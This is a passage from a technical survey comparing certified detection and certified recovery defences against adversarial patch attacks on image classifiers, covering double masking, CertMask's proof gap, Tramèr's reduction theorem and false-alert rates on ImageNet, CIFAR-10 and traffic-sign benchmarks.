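| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

All the PatchCURE rows use the strips described above. With the split after the last attention layer, the defence is almost as fast as the undefended network. Only an average over the features and a simple final classification step remain to be repeated. Compared with PatchCleanser's most robust setting, it gives up about 4 percentage points of clean accuracy and 17 points of certified accuracy, but it runs about 90 times faster. (PatchCleanser's figures here are slightly lower than in its own paper, which used a network trained on additional data.)

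PatchCURE is a good choice when a system has to process camera images in real time, and PatchCleanser is a good choice when robustness matters more than speed. The speeds are for an RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card. A computer built into a car might be much slower. Smaller groups are also more robust to larger patches, because corruption doesn't spread as far from the patch.

### CertMask's missing step

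Double masking remained the standard method for several years after its publication. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts it to classifiers that assign several labels to an image, describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single labels. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, November 2025) claims to do better with a single round of masking, using computation that grows linearly with the number of masks.

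CertMask uses enough overlapping masks to hide every possible patch several times over. Its theorems establish when a mask hides a patch and how many masks are necessary to hide every patch position at least k times. Lyu and colleagues also give layouts that achieve this coverage. What the theorems prove is therefore the following condition:

for every allowed patch position, at least k masks hide the whole patch.

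This is a stronger version of the covering property, and it concerns only the geometry of the masks. None of the theorems shows that the defence returns the correct label. The rule for choosing the label is in the system description. If all the masked copies get the same label, CertMask returns it. If not, and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one.

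The idea behind the rule is that the k copies without the patch will share the correct label, while the attacker turns all the others to the same wrong label. But an attacker doesn't have to change every label. Suppose k is 6, there are 1,176 masks, and every masked copy of a clean sign has the label 50. The attacker adds a patch that exactly six masks hide, so six copies are certain to keep the label 50. A certificate has to allow for any combination of labels on the other 1,170:

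| Labels on the attacked sign | What the rule does | Label returned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 copies say 50 and 1,170 say 100 | Chooses the label that appears exactly six times | 50 |
| 7 copies say 50 and 1,169 say 100 | Finds no label that appears exactly six times, so chooses the most common | 100 |
| 1,170 copies say 50 and 6 say 100 | Chooses the label that appears exactly six times | 100 |

In the second row, the attack succeeds because one extra copy gets the correct label. This could easily happen by accident. A mask that hides all but a thin edge of the patch may be enough to restore the correct label, and CertMask's layout includes many masks that overlap the patch without fully covering it. In the third row, the rule returns the wrong label although almost every copy is labeled correctly.

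These examples show that the proven condition doesn't guarantee recovery, even when every masked copy of the clean image is classified correctly, though a real patch may not be able to produce such labels on a particular image and classifier. Double masking would return the correct label in all three cases on an image with two-mask correctness, because its proof holds even if the attacker chooses every label that the patch can influence.

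The claim about cost also needs qualification. The example's total of 1,176 masks comes from CertMask's formula for its ImageNet setting with a 2% patch, where the masks are 48 pixels wide. A single round would take 1,176 classifier runs per image. PatchCleanser with 36 masks usually needs 36 runs, and at most 666 if it stores its results. Challenger masking already offered a worst case that grows linearly, along with a proof. Lyu and colleagues report no run times that could show a practical advantage. They also attribute part of their improvement to removing randomness from PatchCleanser's masking, but PatchCleanser's masks have fixed positions.

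Because of those problems, the reported gains are hard to accept as an improvement in certified recovery. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, both with a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 96.4% and 89.1% against a 2.4% patch.

The ImageNet figure is close to the certified accuracy of 74.3% to 74.6% that Xiang and colleagues list in the PatchCURE paper for two detectors using vision transformers. This would make sense if CertMask's check tests only whether the classifier labels every single-mask copy of the clean image correctly, which is enough to certify detection. Such a check could also explain why certified accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.0% when Lyu and colleagues increased k from 1 to 6 against a 3% patch, since more masks would give the classifier more opportunities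 to make a mistake.

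## How much certified accuracy does recovery give up?

On ImageNet, recovery certifies about 12 percentage points fewer images than detection when both use the same vision transformer, the same masks and a patch covering 2% of the image. The gap widens as the patch grows. It almost disappears if the detector must also avoid raising false alarms on nearly all the clean images it labels correctly.

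### Recovery certificates are almost a subset of detection certificates

Two-mask correctness includes the single-mask condition for certified detection, so with the same base classifier and mask set, every image that double masking certifies for recovery is also certified for detection.

In rare cases, an image can count towards certified accuracy for recovery but not for detection, because certified accuracy counts only the images that the defence classifies correctly. This can happen when the classifier mislabels a photograph only when nothing is masked. Double masking still returns the correct label, but the detector returns the wrong one with an alert. With a 32-pixel patch, Zhou and colleagues found no such photographs for a vision transformer and nine for a ResNet among the 50,000 ImageNet test images, which changes certified accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points.

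The gap between certified detection accuracy and certified recovery accuracy is almost exactly the share of images that the classifier gets right under each mask alone but wrong under some pair of masks. With 36 masks, the detection check covers 36 masked copies of each image. The recovery check covers those and 630 more with two masks each, which are harder to classify because two masks usually hide more of the image than one.

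None of this holds when the classifiers or the masks differ, and most published figures for detection and recovery differ in both.

### The one direct comparison

To compare the two guarantees under matched conditions, Xiang and colleagues rebuilt Minority Reports with the vision transformer and mask set that PatchCleanser used. They tested both defences on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. Minority Reports reached 74.3% certified accuracy for detection, and PatchCleanser reached 62.1% for recovery. About one in six of the images certified for detection were therefore not certified for recovery.

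The 74.3% comes from the setting of Minority Reports that certifies the most images. The defender can tune the detector to ignore weaker disagreements, which reduces alerts on clean images. When Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences at a clean accuracy of about 84%, both had a certified accuracy of about 60%.

Clean accuracy here counts an alert as an error, so the basic detector handles a clean image correctly only if the whole image and all the masked copies get the true label. Such an image also has certified detection, so the detector's clean accuracy equals its certified accuracy. A basic detector with 74% certified accuracy would also have 74% clean accuracy, about ten points below PatchCleanser's 83.9%.

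To raise its clean accuracy, the detector has to tolerate some disagreements. It can then no longer certify images on which an attack might cause only disagreements that the detector tolerates.

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, raising clean accuracy sharply reduced certified accuracy for detection. Their main base classifier was a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer that first learns to fill in missing parts of images. It labelled 82.5% of ImageNet images correctly. With the basic rule, certified accuracy and clean accuracy, counting alerts as errors, were both 69.3%. They also tested the rule from PatchGuard++, which ignores a contradicting copy unless the classifier's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, clean accuracy rose to about 81%, and certified accuracy fell to 51.5%. PatchCleanser also loses about one point of clean accuracy and has a certified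 accuracy for recovery of 62.1%, but it uses a more accurate classifier.

Detection's advantage in certified accuracy depends on accepting alerts on clean images. The advantage is about 12 points for a system that can easily handle those alerts, but it may disappear for one that needs a usable label for nearly every clean image.

### Reading the later figures

Later papers report certified detection accuracy between 65% and 75% for vision transformers with the basic rule. The results below are for ImageNet and a 32 × 32 pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image.

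| Defence | Base classifier | Certified accuracy | Alerts on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: Minority Reports, rebuilt by Xiang and colleagues | Vision transformer | 74.3% | Lower the clean accuracy |
| Detection: PatchCensor, Huang and colleagues | Vision transformer | 69.4% | Ignored in the clean accuracy |
| Detection: ViP, Li and colleagues | Masked autoencoder | 74.6% | Ignored in the clean accuracy |
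| Detection: basic rule, Zhou and colleagues | Masked autoencoder | 69.3% | Ignored in the clean accuracy |
| Detection: basic rule, Zhou and colleagues | Vision transformer | 64.9% | Ignored in the clean accuracy |
| Detection: basic rule, Zhou and colleagues | ResNet | 55.9% | Ignored in the clean accuracy |
| Recovery: PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues | Vision transformer | 62.1% | Never raised |
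| Recovery: PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues | ResNet | 53.0% | Never raised |
| Recovery: ViP, Li and colleagues | Masked autoencoder | 40.3% | Never raised |

The last column matters for clean accuracy only. PatchCensor's clean accuracy of 81.8%, for example, is simply the accuracy of its undefended classifier. The certified figures for the basic rule are the same either way. (HiCert reaches 82.0% in one setting because it can certify images on which it also raises an alert, at the price of many more alerts on clean images.)

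The PatchCensor figure is uncertain because Huang and colleagues give 69.4% in their main table but 67.1% in the abstract and the discussion of the results.

Only the first detection figure and the first recovery figure are directly comparable. The results for the basic rule show a much smaller gap of about three points, which understates how much accuracy recovery gives up because the recovery method, PatchCleanser, had the better classifier. Detection reached 64.9% and recovery 62.1% with the vision transformers, and 55.9% and 53.0% with the ResNets. Zhou and colleagues built their masks in the same way as PatchCleanser but used different trained networks. Without a defence, their vision transformer was right on 81.7% of the images, compared with 84.8% for PatchCleanser's. Xiang and colleagues had also trained PatchCleanser's networks on images with blanked-out squares.

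ViP, by contrast, overstates how much accuracy recovery gives up. Li and colleagues report certified accuracies for detection and recovery that differ by 34 points for masked autoencoders, but most of that gap reflects the weakness of their recovery method, a vote over vertical strips. Each vote uses a strip 19 pixels wide, less than a tenth of the image, whereas the detector sees more than nine-tenths of it. Li and colleagues had to fine-tune the network to read such strips, which lowered its clean accuracy from 83.7% to 70.4%. Their method also doesn't require the patch size when it classifies an image, and they acknowledge that PatchCleanser, which does, recovers far more images. With a larger masked autoencoder, their certified accuracy for recovery rose to 45.4%, still well short of double masking.

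The choice of classifier can affect certified accuracy almost as much as the choice of guarantee. Li and colleagues compared three transformers under the same detection guarantee. The original vision transformer certified 67.2% of the images, and DeiT, a transformer trained with more heavily altered images, certified 71.4%, although the two had nearly equal clean accuracy. The masked autoencoder certified 74.6%, more than seven points above the original vision transformer.

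The best recovery figure today is harder to identify. CertMask claims 75.5%, but no proof of recovery supports that figure. Better training has raised the results of double masking, as described below.

### Larger patches widen the gap

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with larger patches while keeping the number of masks at 36. Li and colleagues tested detection at the same patch sizes for ViP and PatchVeto, an early version of PatchCensor that uses an ordinary vision transformer.

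| Patch side | Share of the image | Recovery, PatchCleanser | Detection, PatchVeto | Detection, ViP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 74.6% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 46.1% | 56.4% | 67.2% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 20.5% | 37.1% | 53.4% |

The gap in certified accuracy between PatchCleanser and PatchVeto grows from 5 percentage points at the smallest patch size to 17 at the largest. The gap between PatchCleanser and ViP grows from 13 to 33. The networks and masks differ, so the size of each gap is only a rough guide to what recovery gives up, but the trend is the same for both detectors.

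The masks explain much of the trend. Applying PatchCleanser's formula for 36 masks to each patch size gives the following areas:

| Patch side | Mask side | Hidden by one mask | Most that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 8% | 16% |
| 64 pixels | 90 pixels | 16% | 32% |
| 112 pixels | 130 pixels | 34% | 65% |

Against a 112-pixel patch, a detection certificate requires the classifier to recognise the object with a third of the image missing. A recovery certificate requires this with nearly two-thirds missing in the worst case, which hides many objects completely.

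Detection against the 112-pixel patch hides about as much of the image as recovery does against the 64-pixel patch, and the certified accuracies are also close. Zhou and colleagues report that against the 112-pixel patch, certified accuracy for their basic detector, with masks built by PatchCleanser's method, fell to 65.6% of its value for a 16-pixel patch, which works out at about 47%. PatchCleanser's recovery figure for the 64-pixel patch is 46.1%. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the detector used a masked autoencoder and PatchCleanser a different transformer. Still, it suggests that recovery gives up certified accuracy largely because it has to hide twice the area.

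The certificate depends on the masks, so a defense designed for a 64-pixel patch gets the certified accuracy for 64 pixels even if every real patch is half as wide. Xiang and colleagues found that overestimating the patch size hardly changed PatchCleanser's clean accuracy but reduced its certified accuracy for recovery by 16 points. The same overestimate would lower certified accuracy by about 11 points for PatchVeto and about 7 for ViP.

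### Easy images, small objects and traffic signs

A detector's certified accuracy can't exceed its classifier's undefended accuracy, which is the share of images the classifier labels correctly without a mask. This limits how large the gap between certified detection and certified recovery can be on a given dataset. The results below are for PatchCleanser's vision transformer. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

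| Dataset | Patch area | Undefended accuracy | Certified accuracy for recovery | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 2% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 3.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 99.0% | 89.1% | 9.9 points |
| ImageNet | 2% | 84.8% | 62.1% | 22.7 points |

The limits are approximate because training on partly hidden images can slightly change the undefended accuracy. On ImageNette, recovery gives up very little compared with any of the detectors. The ten classes are distinct enough that the classifier still has plenty of evidence when two masks cover part of the object. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar, the masks may hide a small detail that distinguishes the true label from another.

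On CIFAR-10, some published certified accuracies are higher for recovery than for detection. Huang and colleagues report 84.1% for detection in their main comparison and 88.9% in another experiment, both below PatchCleanser's 89.1% for recovery. These results don't show that recovery is easier, because by the subset argument, a basic detector with PatchCleanser's classifier and masks would certify at least 89.1% of the images for detection, apart from any that the classifier mislabels only when nothing is masked.

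The same reversal occurs when the attacker can use two patches. PatchCleanser then applies masks in pairs, so that some pair hides both patches, and certifies an image if the classifier is right under every combination of four masks. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of 500 ImageNet images for recovery against two patches of 1% each. ViP's certified accuracy for detection against patches of this size is 33.3%. It is lower because each of ViP's masks hides about half the image, more than PatchCleanser's four small masks do together.

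Small objects hurt recovery much more when the defence relies on voting. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 photographs, padded them back to 32 × 32 pixels, and retrained the networks on these images. They compared PatchCensor with De-randomized Smoothing and with PatchGuard, another recovery defence that combines evidence from small regions. The patch was 5 × 5 pixels throughout.

| Side of the shrunken photograph | Detection, PatchCensor | Recovery, PatchGuard | Recovery, De-randomized Smoothing |
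|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (original) | 88.9% | 53.2% | 51.9% |
| 24 pixels | 77.9% | 33.2% | 31.0% |
| 20 pixels | 66.6% | 10.8% | 1.0% |

When the photograph is 20 pixels wide, the patch still covers 2.4% of the padded image but more than 6% of the photograph. Fewer of the small regions contain any part of the object, so the correct label no longer leads by enough votes to survive the attack.

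Huang and colleagues found a similar difference on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the fifth of the images where the object was smallest relative to the picture, PatchCensor certified detection for 51.0%, while PatchGuard certified recovery for 18.7% and De-randomized Smoothing for 11.0%. They prefer detection because of these results, but their comparison leaves out PatchCleanser, whose double masking lets the classifier see most of the image. PatchCleanser also has trouble with small objects, though probably less.

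On traffic signs, the gap depends heavily on training. Zhou and colleagues report 42.8% certified accuracy for detection with a ResNet on the German benchmark, against a patch of only 16 pixels. Saxena and colleagues obtained 4.8% for recovery with normal training, but their patch had nearly five times the area, which accounts for some of the difference. A second mask can also hide the part of a number that the first leaves visible.

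The recovery figure was 60.0% with training on masked signs. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned their transformer on signs with missing regions and report 83.7% for detection, but Zhou and colleagues point out that another table in the same paper gives 70.3%. The remaining difference is 10 or 24 points, depending on which figure is right, and the networks and patch sizes still don't match.

### Labelling every pixel

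Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image, for example to separate the road from the pavement. *Certified Defences against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2023) applies both guarantees to this task. Zhou and colleagues note that its detector uses one-mask agreement for each pixel. On average, the defences certified 63% of the pixels for detection against a patch covering 1% of the image, and 46% for recovery against a patch covering 0.5%.

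The recovery result is for a patch of half the area, so the difference of 17 points doesn't measure how much accuracy recovery gives up. At equal patch sizes, the difference would probably be larger. Recovery also shows the network much less of the scene in each masked copy than detection does, since detection hides only a small region. The copies vote on the label of each pixel in recovery, whereas they must all agree in detection. Part of the difference therefore comes from voting, which is also a problem with ViP's comparison.

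A percentage of certified pixels isn't comparable with a percentage of certified images. In an image of a street, nearly all of the road and sky may be certified, but none of a pedestrian who fills only a few pixels.

### Training on the hardest masks

PatchCleanser's training blanks out random squares, but the classifier learns little from the many that cover the background. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead train the classifier on the masks that make images hardest for it to classify.

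Ideally, the training program would try every pair of masks on each image and keep the pair that causes the largest error. With 36 masks, that would take 666 classifications per image at every pass through the training data. Saha and colleagues use a shortcut called Greedy Cutout:

1. The program tries the masks one at a time and keeps the one that increases the classifier's error the most.
2. With this mask in place, it tries adding each of the others and again keeps the one that increases the error the most.
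3. It trains the classifier to give the correct label for the image under both masks.

For a set of 36 masks, such a search needs at most 72 classifications. It can miss the worst pair, because two masks that do little harm separately may together hide everything that identifies the object. Missing that pair doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the certification check still covers every pair.

On ImageNet, Greedy Cutout raised a vision transformer's certified recovery accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% against a patch covering 3% of the image. A certificate against a 3% square also holds for a 2% square, so this network matches PatchCleanser's 62.1% against a 2% patch while also defending against a patch 50% larger in area.

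This gain may not narrow the gap by the full four points. A classifier that is more accurate under two masks will probably be more accurate under one, so a detector using the same network may also certify more images. The gap narrows only if the training raises certified accuracy more for recovery than for detection.

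## Is recovering the label inherently harder than detecting the attack?

The measured gap between detection and recovery could have three explanations, and the evidence for each is different:

- **Algorithms.** Present recovery methods may certify fewer images only because nobody has found a better one.
- **Computation.** A detector may already hold enough information to recover the label, but extracting it may take too long.
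- **Information.** Some attacked images may not contain enough evidence to determine the label, however much computation the defender can afford.

A theorem about detectors and classifiers helps to tell these explanations apart.

### From a detector to a recovery defence

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a detector for attacks of a given size can build a recovery defence for attacks of half that size. He measures an attack's size as the distance between the clean and attacked images. This distance must be a metric, so it must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two images is never more than the total distance through a third.

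Let D(x) be the detector's output for an image x, either a label or an alert. For a clean image x with true label y, the detector is robust at distance ε if

D(x) = y, and D(x′) is either y or an alert for every x′ within distance ε of x.

The condition D(x) = y rules out a detector that always raises an alert.

The recovery defence handles an incoming image x′ as follows:

1. If the detector gives x′ a label, the defence returns it.
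2. If the detector raises an alert, the defence searches all images within distance ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector labels without an alert. It returns that label.
3. If there is no such image, the defence returns a random label.

Suppose x′ is an attacked image within ε/2 of a clean image x on which the detector is robust. If the detector gives x′ a label, that label must be y, the true label of x. If it raises an alert, the search is certain to find an image that the detector labels without an alert, because x is such an image and is within ε/2 of x′.

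The search may find some other image u instead. But u is within ε/2 of x′, and x′ is within ε/2 of x, so u is within ε of x by the triangle inequality. The detector must therefore label u as y or raise an alert. It didn't raise an alert, so the label is y.

For a detector built on a neural network, the search is an optimisation problem that Tramèr calls intractable. His theorem gives an explicit recovery defence, but the search usually makes it impossible to run in practice.

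The construction needs no extra training data, because it uses the trained detector unchanged. Tramèr also doubts that computation is the main obstacle to robust classifiers, since the evidence suggests a shortage of data. He therefore treats a strong claim about detection as equivalent to a strong claim about recovery at half the distance. Of 14 published detectors without certificates, 12 had results that implied classifiers far better than any known. For one, the reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% at a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and researchers later broke several of them.

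Certified defences fit the theorem more closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% when the attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, and a certified classifier reached 39% against changes of up to 4 steps. When both limits were doubled, the detector reached 32% and the classifier 33%. Tramèr cautions that the theorem is less informative for certified defences, because any robust classifier can be certified with unlimited computation by checking every nearby image.

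### Counting patches

Tramèr leaves adversarial patches as an open problem because the size of a patch isn't a metric. Suppose we measure the difference between two images by the side of the smallest square that contains every changed pixel. A 32-pixel patch in the top left corner counts as 32, and so does one in the bottom right. But the smallest square containing both is as wide as the whole 224-pixel image, which is more than 32 + 32.

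Counting patches instead of pixels avoids this problem. The following derivation extends Tramèr's argument and is not in his paper. Here, the distance between two images is the smallest number of allowed patches that together cover every pixel where the images differ. This distance is symmetric and is zero only for identical images. It also obeys the triangle inequality, because the patches that cover the differences between images A and B, combined with those that cover the differences between B and C, cover every difference between A and C.

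A detector D that withstands two patches yields a recovery defence that withstands one. Let A₁(x) be the set of images that an attacker can produce from x with one patch, and A₂(x) the set for two patches. Suppose D(x) = y, and D(v) is either y or an alert for every v in A₂(x). The attacker places a patch on region P, producing x′.

1. The image x′ belongs to A₂(x), because a second patch may leave its pixels unchanged. If the detector gives x′ a label, that label is therefore y.
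2. If the detector raises an alert, the defence searches A₁(x′). This set contains x, because restoring the original pixels in P turns x′ back into x. The search therefore has at least one image to find.
3. Let u be any image that the search finds. It differs from x′ only inside some patch region Q, and x′ differs from x only inside P. So u differs from x only inside P and Q, and belongs to A₂(x).
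4. The detector must label u as y or raise an alert. The search selected u because there was no alert, so the defence returns y.

The same argument turns a detector for 2K patches into a recovery defence for K patches. It does not apply to a detector that withstands only one patch.

Tramèr also proves the converse of his theorem, which carries over to patches. A recovery defence for one patch can be turned into a detector for two patches, which raises an alert if changing one more patch region could change the returned label. His proof needs an image halfway between the clean and attacked images, and undoing one of the two patches gives such an image.

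Searching A₁(x′) directly is hopeless. At each position of a 32-pixel patch, there are about 10^7398 ways to fill it with ordinary 8-bit colours.

Double masking avoids this search. Its second round in effect runs a masking detector on each masked copy whose predicted label differs from the majority. Like Tramèr's construction, it therefore looks for a related image that passes a detector, but it tests at most 35 candidates. It can blank out the suspected region because the base classifier can find the label without the original pixels.

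The infeasible search comes from treating the detector as a black box. A masking defence can exploit how the detector works, so recovery does not inherently require that search.

### Images that no algorithm can recover

Limits on information are harder to avoid. For example, speed-limit signs might show the same number once, twice or three times and otherwise be identical. The copies are far enough apart that one patch can change only one, and the detector must not raise an alert on any genuine sign. An attacker then changes one number on a 50 km/h sign to 100.

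| Numbers on the genuine sign | Numbers after the attack | Can any detector guarantee an alert? | Can any defence guarantee recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | No, this is also a genuine 100 sign | No |
| 50, 50 | 50, 100 | Yes, no genuine sign has different numbers | No, a patched 100 sign could look the same |
| 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 100 | Yes | Yes, by taking the most common number |

With two numbers, the same attacked image can come from a 50 sign or a 100 sign, so any label the defence returns is wrong for one of them. Recovery is therefore impossible even with unlimited computation. To detect the attack, the defence only needs to recognise that neither sign looks like this without a patch.

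With three numbers, a detector can also withstand two patches, since two changes still leave one number that differs from the others. This is the same relationship as in the derivation. Tramèr compares his construction to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so the receiver can repair it. A code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Recovery is therefore inherently harder than detection against the same number of patches, but only for images like the sign with two numbers. We can't tell from certified accuracy how common such images are, because an image without a recovery certificate might get one with a better classifier or algorithm.

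### Several patches and other shapes

The factor of two also appears in the number of masks. Against K patches, Xiang and colleagues use every combination of K masks, at least one of which hides all the patches. Certifying recovery requires the correct label under every combination of 2K masks. A basic detector needs only the combinations of K masks. With 36 masks available for each patch, the numbers of distinct masked copies to check are:

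| Patches | Detection: masks at a time | Detection: copies to check | Recovery: masks at a time | Recovery: copies to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 2 | 666 |
| 2 | 2 | 666 | 4 | 66,711 |

The 666 copies needed to certify detection of two patches are the same ones needed to certify recovery from one. A basic detector using pairs of PatchCleanser's masks would therefore certify about 62% of ImageNet images against two 2% patches, matching PatchCleanser's recovery figure for one. (The only exceptions would be images that the classifier mislabels when nothing is masked.)

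Li and colleagues certify far fewer images for detection of two patches, because ViP covers both patches with one large mask:

| Side of each patch | Share of the image hidden by each mask | Vision transformer | DeiT | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 pixels | 41% | 22.2% | 35.5% | 42.0% |
| 18–33 pixels | 51% | 12.5% | 26.4% | 33.3% |
| 34–49 pixels | 62% | 4.3% | 16.6% | 23.9% |
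| 50–65 pixels | 73% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 14.1% |
| 66–81 pixels | 86% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 4.8% |

The masks probably contribute more to the low figures for large patches than the patches themselves do, although Li and colleagues attribute those figures to the patches covering most of the important information. Two 81-pixel patches fill at most 26% of the image, but the mask hides 86% of it. Pairs of small masks would leave more of the object visible but would require 666 masked copies instead of ViP's 196.

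Recovery from two patches is harder again. Xiang and colleagues compared different attackers on 500 images from each dataset, with these certified accuracies for recovery:

| What the attacker can place | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square covering 2% of the image | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |
| One square covering 1% | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
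| Any one rectangle covering up to 1% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |

Splitting a 2% patch into two 1% patches keeps the total area the same but lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points. The attacker can choose the two positions independently, so the check has to allow for four masks. If each patch has its own set of 36 masks, four of them can hide about a quarter of the image, compared with 16% for the two masks needed against a single 2% patch.

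Allowing the patch to be any rectangle lowers the defence's ImageNet result by 18 points. The thinnest patch in the defence's set is 5 pixels high and runs across the whole image. With six mask positions, PatchCleanser's formula gives a mask 41 pixels high for this patch, and two such masks can hide more than a third of the image. A detector would also need these masks, but would have to handle only one at a time.

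Clean accuracy on ImageNet was slightly higher with the rectangular masks (85.4%) than with the square ones (84.2%). Xiang and colleagues suggest that a wrong dissenting label is less likely to survive the second round when more masks test it.

### When a patch hides the object

Huang and colleagues chose detection for PatchCensor partly because a patch can hide the region that determines the label. They argue that recovery is then difficult or even impossible, and that warning the user is more sensible than making an unreliable prediction.

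To support this choice, they examined the votes behind the results for PatchGuard and De-randomized Smoothing on shrunken CIFAR-10 images. For each test image, they recorded the leading label's margin over the runner-up. This margin fell for both defences as the images shrank.

De-randomized Smoothing used strips 4 pixels wide against a 5-pixel patch. The patch can touch 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips, so the leading label needs a margin of more than 2 × 8 = 16 votes. When the photographs were 20 pixels wide, most margins had fallen below 16, and almost no images kept their recovery certificate.

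Padding helps explain the collapse, because only 23 of the 32 strips contain any part of a 20-pixel photograph. Even if the other nine cast no votes, the correct label can be certified only when at most three of the 23 vote for its strongest rival, compared with seven of 32 at the original size. Clean accuracy fell much less, from 83% to 67%, so the defence often still chose the right label but by too small a margin to certify it.

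Huang and colleagues also examined full-size photographs that the defences classified correctly but could not certify. The runner-up class was often similar to the correct one, such as cat for dog or truck for car. A narrow piece of the image may not be enough to tell a dog from a cat.

The study shows a weakness of voting over small pieces, but not of recovery in general, since PatchCleanser's double masking needs no margin of votes. Huang and colleagues learned of PatchCleanser only after finishing their draft.

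Their argument about hidden evidence applies to detection as well as to any recovery defence. If a patch can hide everything that distinguishes a 50 sign from a 100 sign, at least one mask in the covering set hides it too. The base classifier then has to label that masked copy without the distinguishing evidence. If it outputs 50 for both signs, the 100 sign fails the check for certified detection. The attacker can also paint a convincing 50 over the hidden number, as with the single-number sign in the table above.

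Huang and colleagues found a case of this kind on ImageNet. Their detector correctly labelled a photograph of a mud turtle. It also labelled 69 of the 122 masked copies correctly, but it labelled the other 53 "terrapin", a similar animal. After an attack, it labelled all 122 copies "terrapin" and so accepted the wrong label as verified.

The same limit appears on traffic signs, where fine-tuned PatchCensor's certified detection accuracy fell from 70.3% against a 2% patch to 28.3% against a 25% patch, although clean accuracy stayed above 96%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the signs fill most of the image, so a large mask is likely to remove important details.

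Hidden evidence therefore gives detection less of an advantage than PatchCensor's argument suggests. Detection still has an advantage when one mask leaves enough of the object visible but two do not. It also lets the system withhold a label when a sticker covers the number on a sign, which is safer than guessing. But the certificate can guarantee an alert for such a sign only if the detector also raises one when there is no patch.

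Recovery becomes easier when the same evidence appears in several places. In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues gave each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own colour. The share of images that De-randomized Smoothing could certify rose from 52.8% to 86.0%, because the colour in even a narrow strip could now identify the digit. They suggest that giving traffic signs more varied textures might help similarly.

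## How often does a certified detector alert when there is no attack?

On ImageNet, the basic masking detector raises an alert on about 24% of clean images when it guards against a patch covering 2% of the image. Slightly more than half of those alerts are on images the classifier labels correctly. Adding a confidence threshold to the rule can cut the alerts to almost none, but this greatly lowers certified accuracy for detection. A different threshold rule certifies nearly every image the classifier labels correctly, but alerts on about half of them.

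### Why masks cause alerts on clean images

The basic rule raises an alert if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image, so a single mask that hides a decisive feature is enough to cause a false alert. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a combination lock. The classifier labels it correctly when the photograph is whole and when the mask misses the dial. When the mask covers the dial, the classifier outputs "padlock" with 95% confidence, which is a reasonable answer for a lock without a visible dial. Another photograph shows a flagpole and a church and is correctly labeled "flagpole", but the classifier outputs "church" with 96% confidence when the flag is hidden.

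The masks are also larger than the patch, so a mask may hide a whole dial even where the patch could hide only part of it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future detectors could use the parts of the image that a mask hides but a patch would leave visible.

Saxena and colleagues found that one central mask made a normally trained network mislabel up to 59% of traffic signs, compared with 2.1% when nothing was masked. The network must therefore have labelled at least 57% of the signs correctly without the mask and incorrectly with it. The study tested recovery, but the basic detection rule would have raised an alert on all of those signs.

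### Counting false alerts and silent errors

Zhou and colleagues measured the alerts on ImageNet with a masked autoencoder as the base classifier, 36 masks and a 32-pixel patch. Their results for the basic rule work out as follows for every 1,000 clean images:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 132 | 693 | 825 |
| Wrong label | 109 | 66 | 175 |

These counts give three measures of how the detector behaves without an attacker:

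- The false alert rate is the share of correctly classified images that trigger an alert. Here it is 132/825, or 16.0%.
- The silent error rate is the share of misclassified images that don't trigger an alert. Here it is 66/175, or about 38% (37.9% before rounding the counts).
- The accuracy among unalerted images is the share of them that have the correct label. Here it is 693/759, or 91.3%.

An alert on a misclassified image doesn't count as false, because the label is wrong even though no attacker caused the error. These alerts make the labels on images without an alert more reliable than those of the undefended classifier, which is right on 82.5% of the images.

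Huang and colleagues got almost the same result for PatchCensor on ImageNet, with a different transformer and masking method. It raised an alert on 24.1% of the clean images, and its accuracy on the rest was 91.4%.

### Two threshold rules

For an image x, a classifier usually outputs a label and a confidence c(x) between 0 and 1. PatchGuard++ and HiCert compare the confidence of each masked copy with a fixed threshold, τ, but they treat low confidence in opposite ways.

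PatchGuard++ ignores a disagreement unless the classifier is confident about it:

w(x) = alert if f(x_M) ≠ f(x) and c(x_M) > τ for at least one mask M.

Xiang and Mittal certify a clean image only if every masked copy is classified correctly with confidence above τ. During an attack, the copy whose mask hides the patch keeps its label and high confidence, so the detector can't ignore it. This condition is stricter than the basic one, so PatchGuard++ certifies fewer images.

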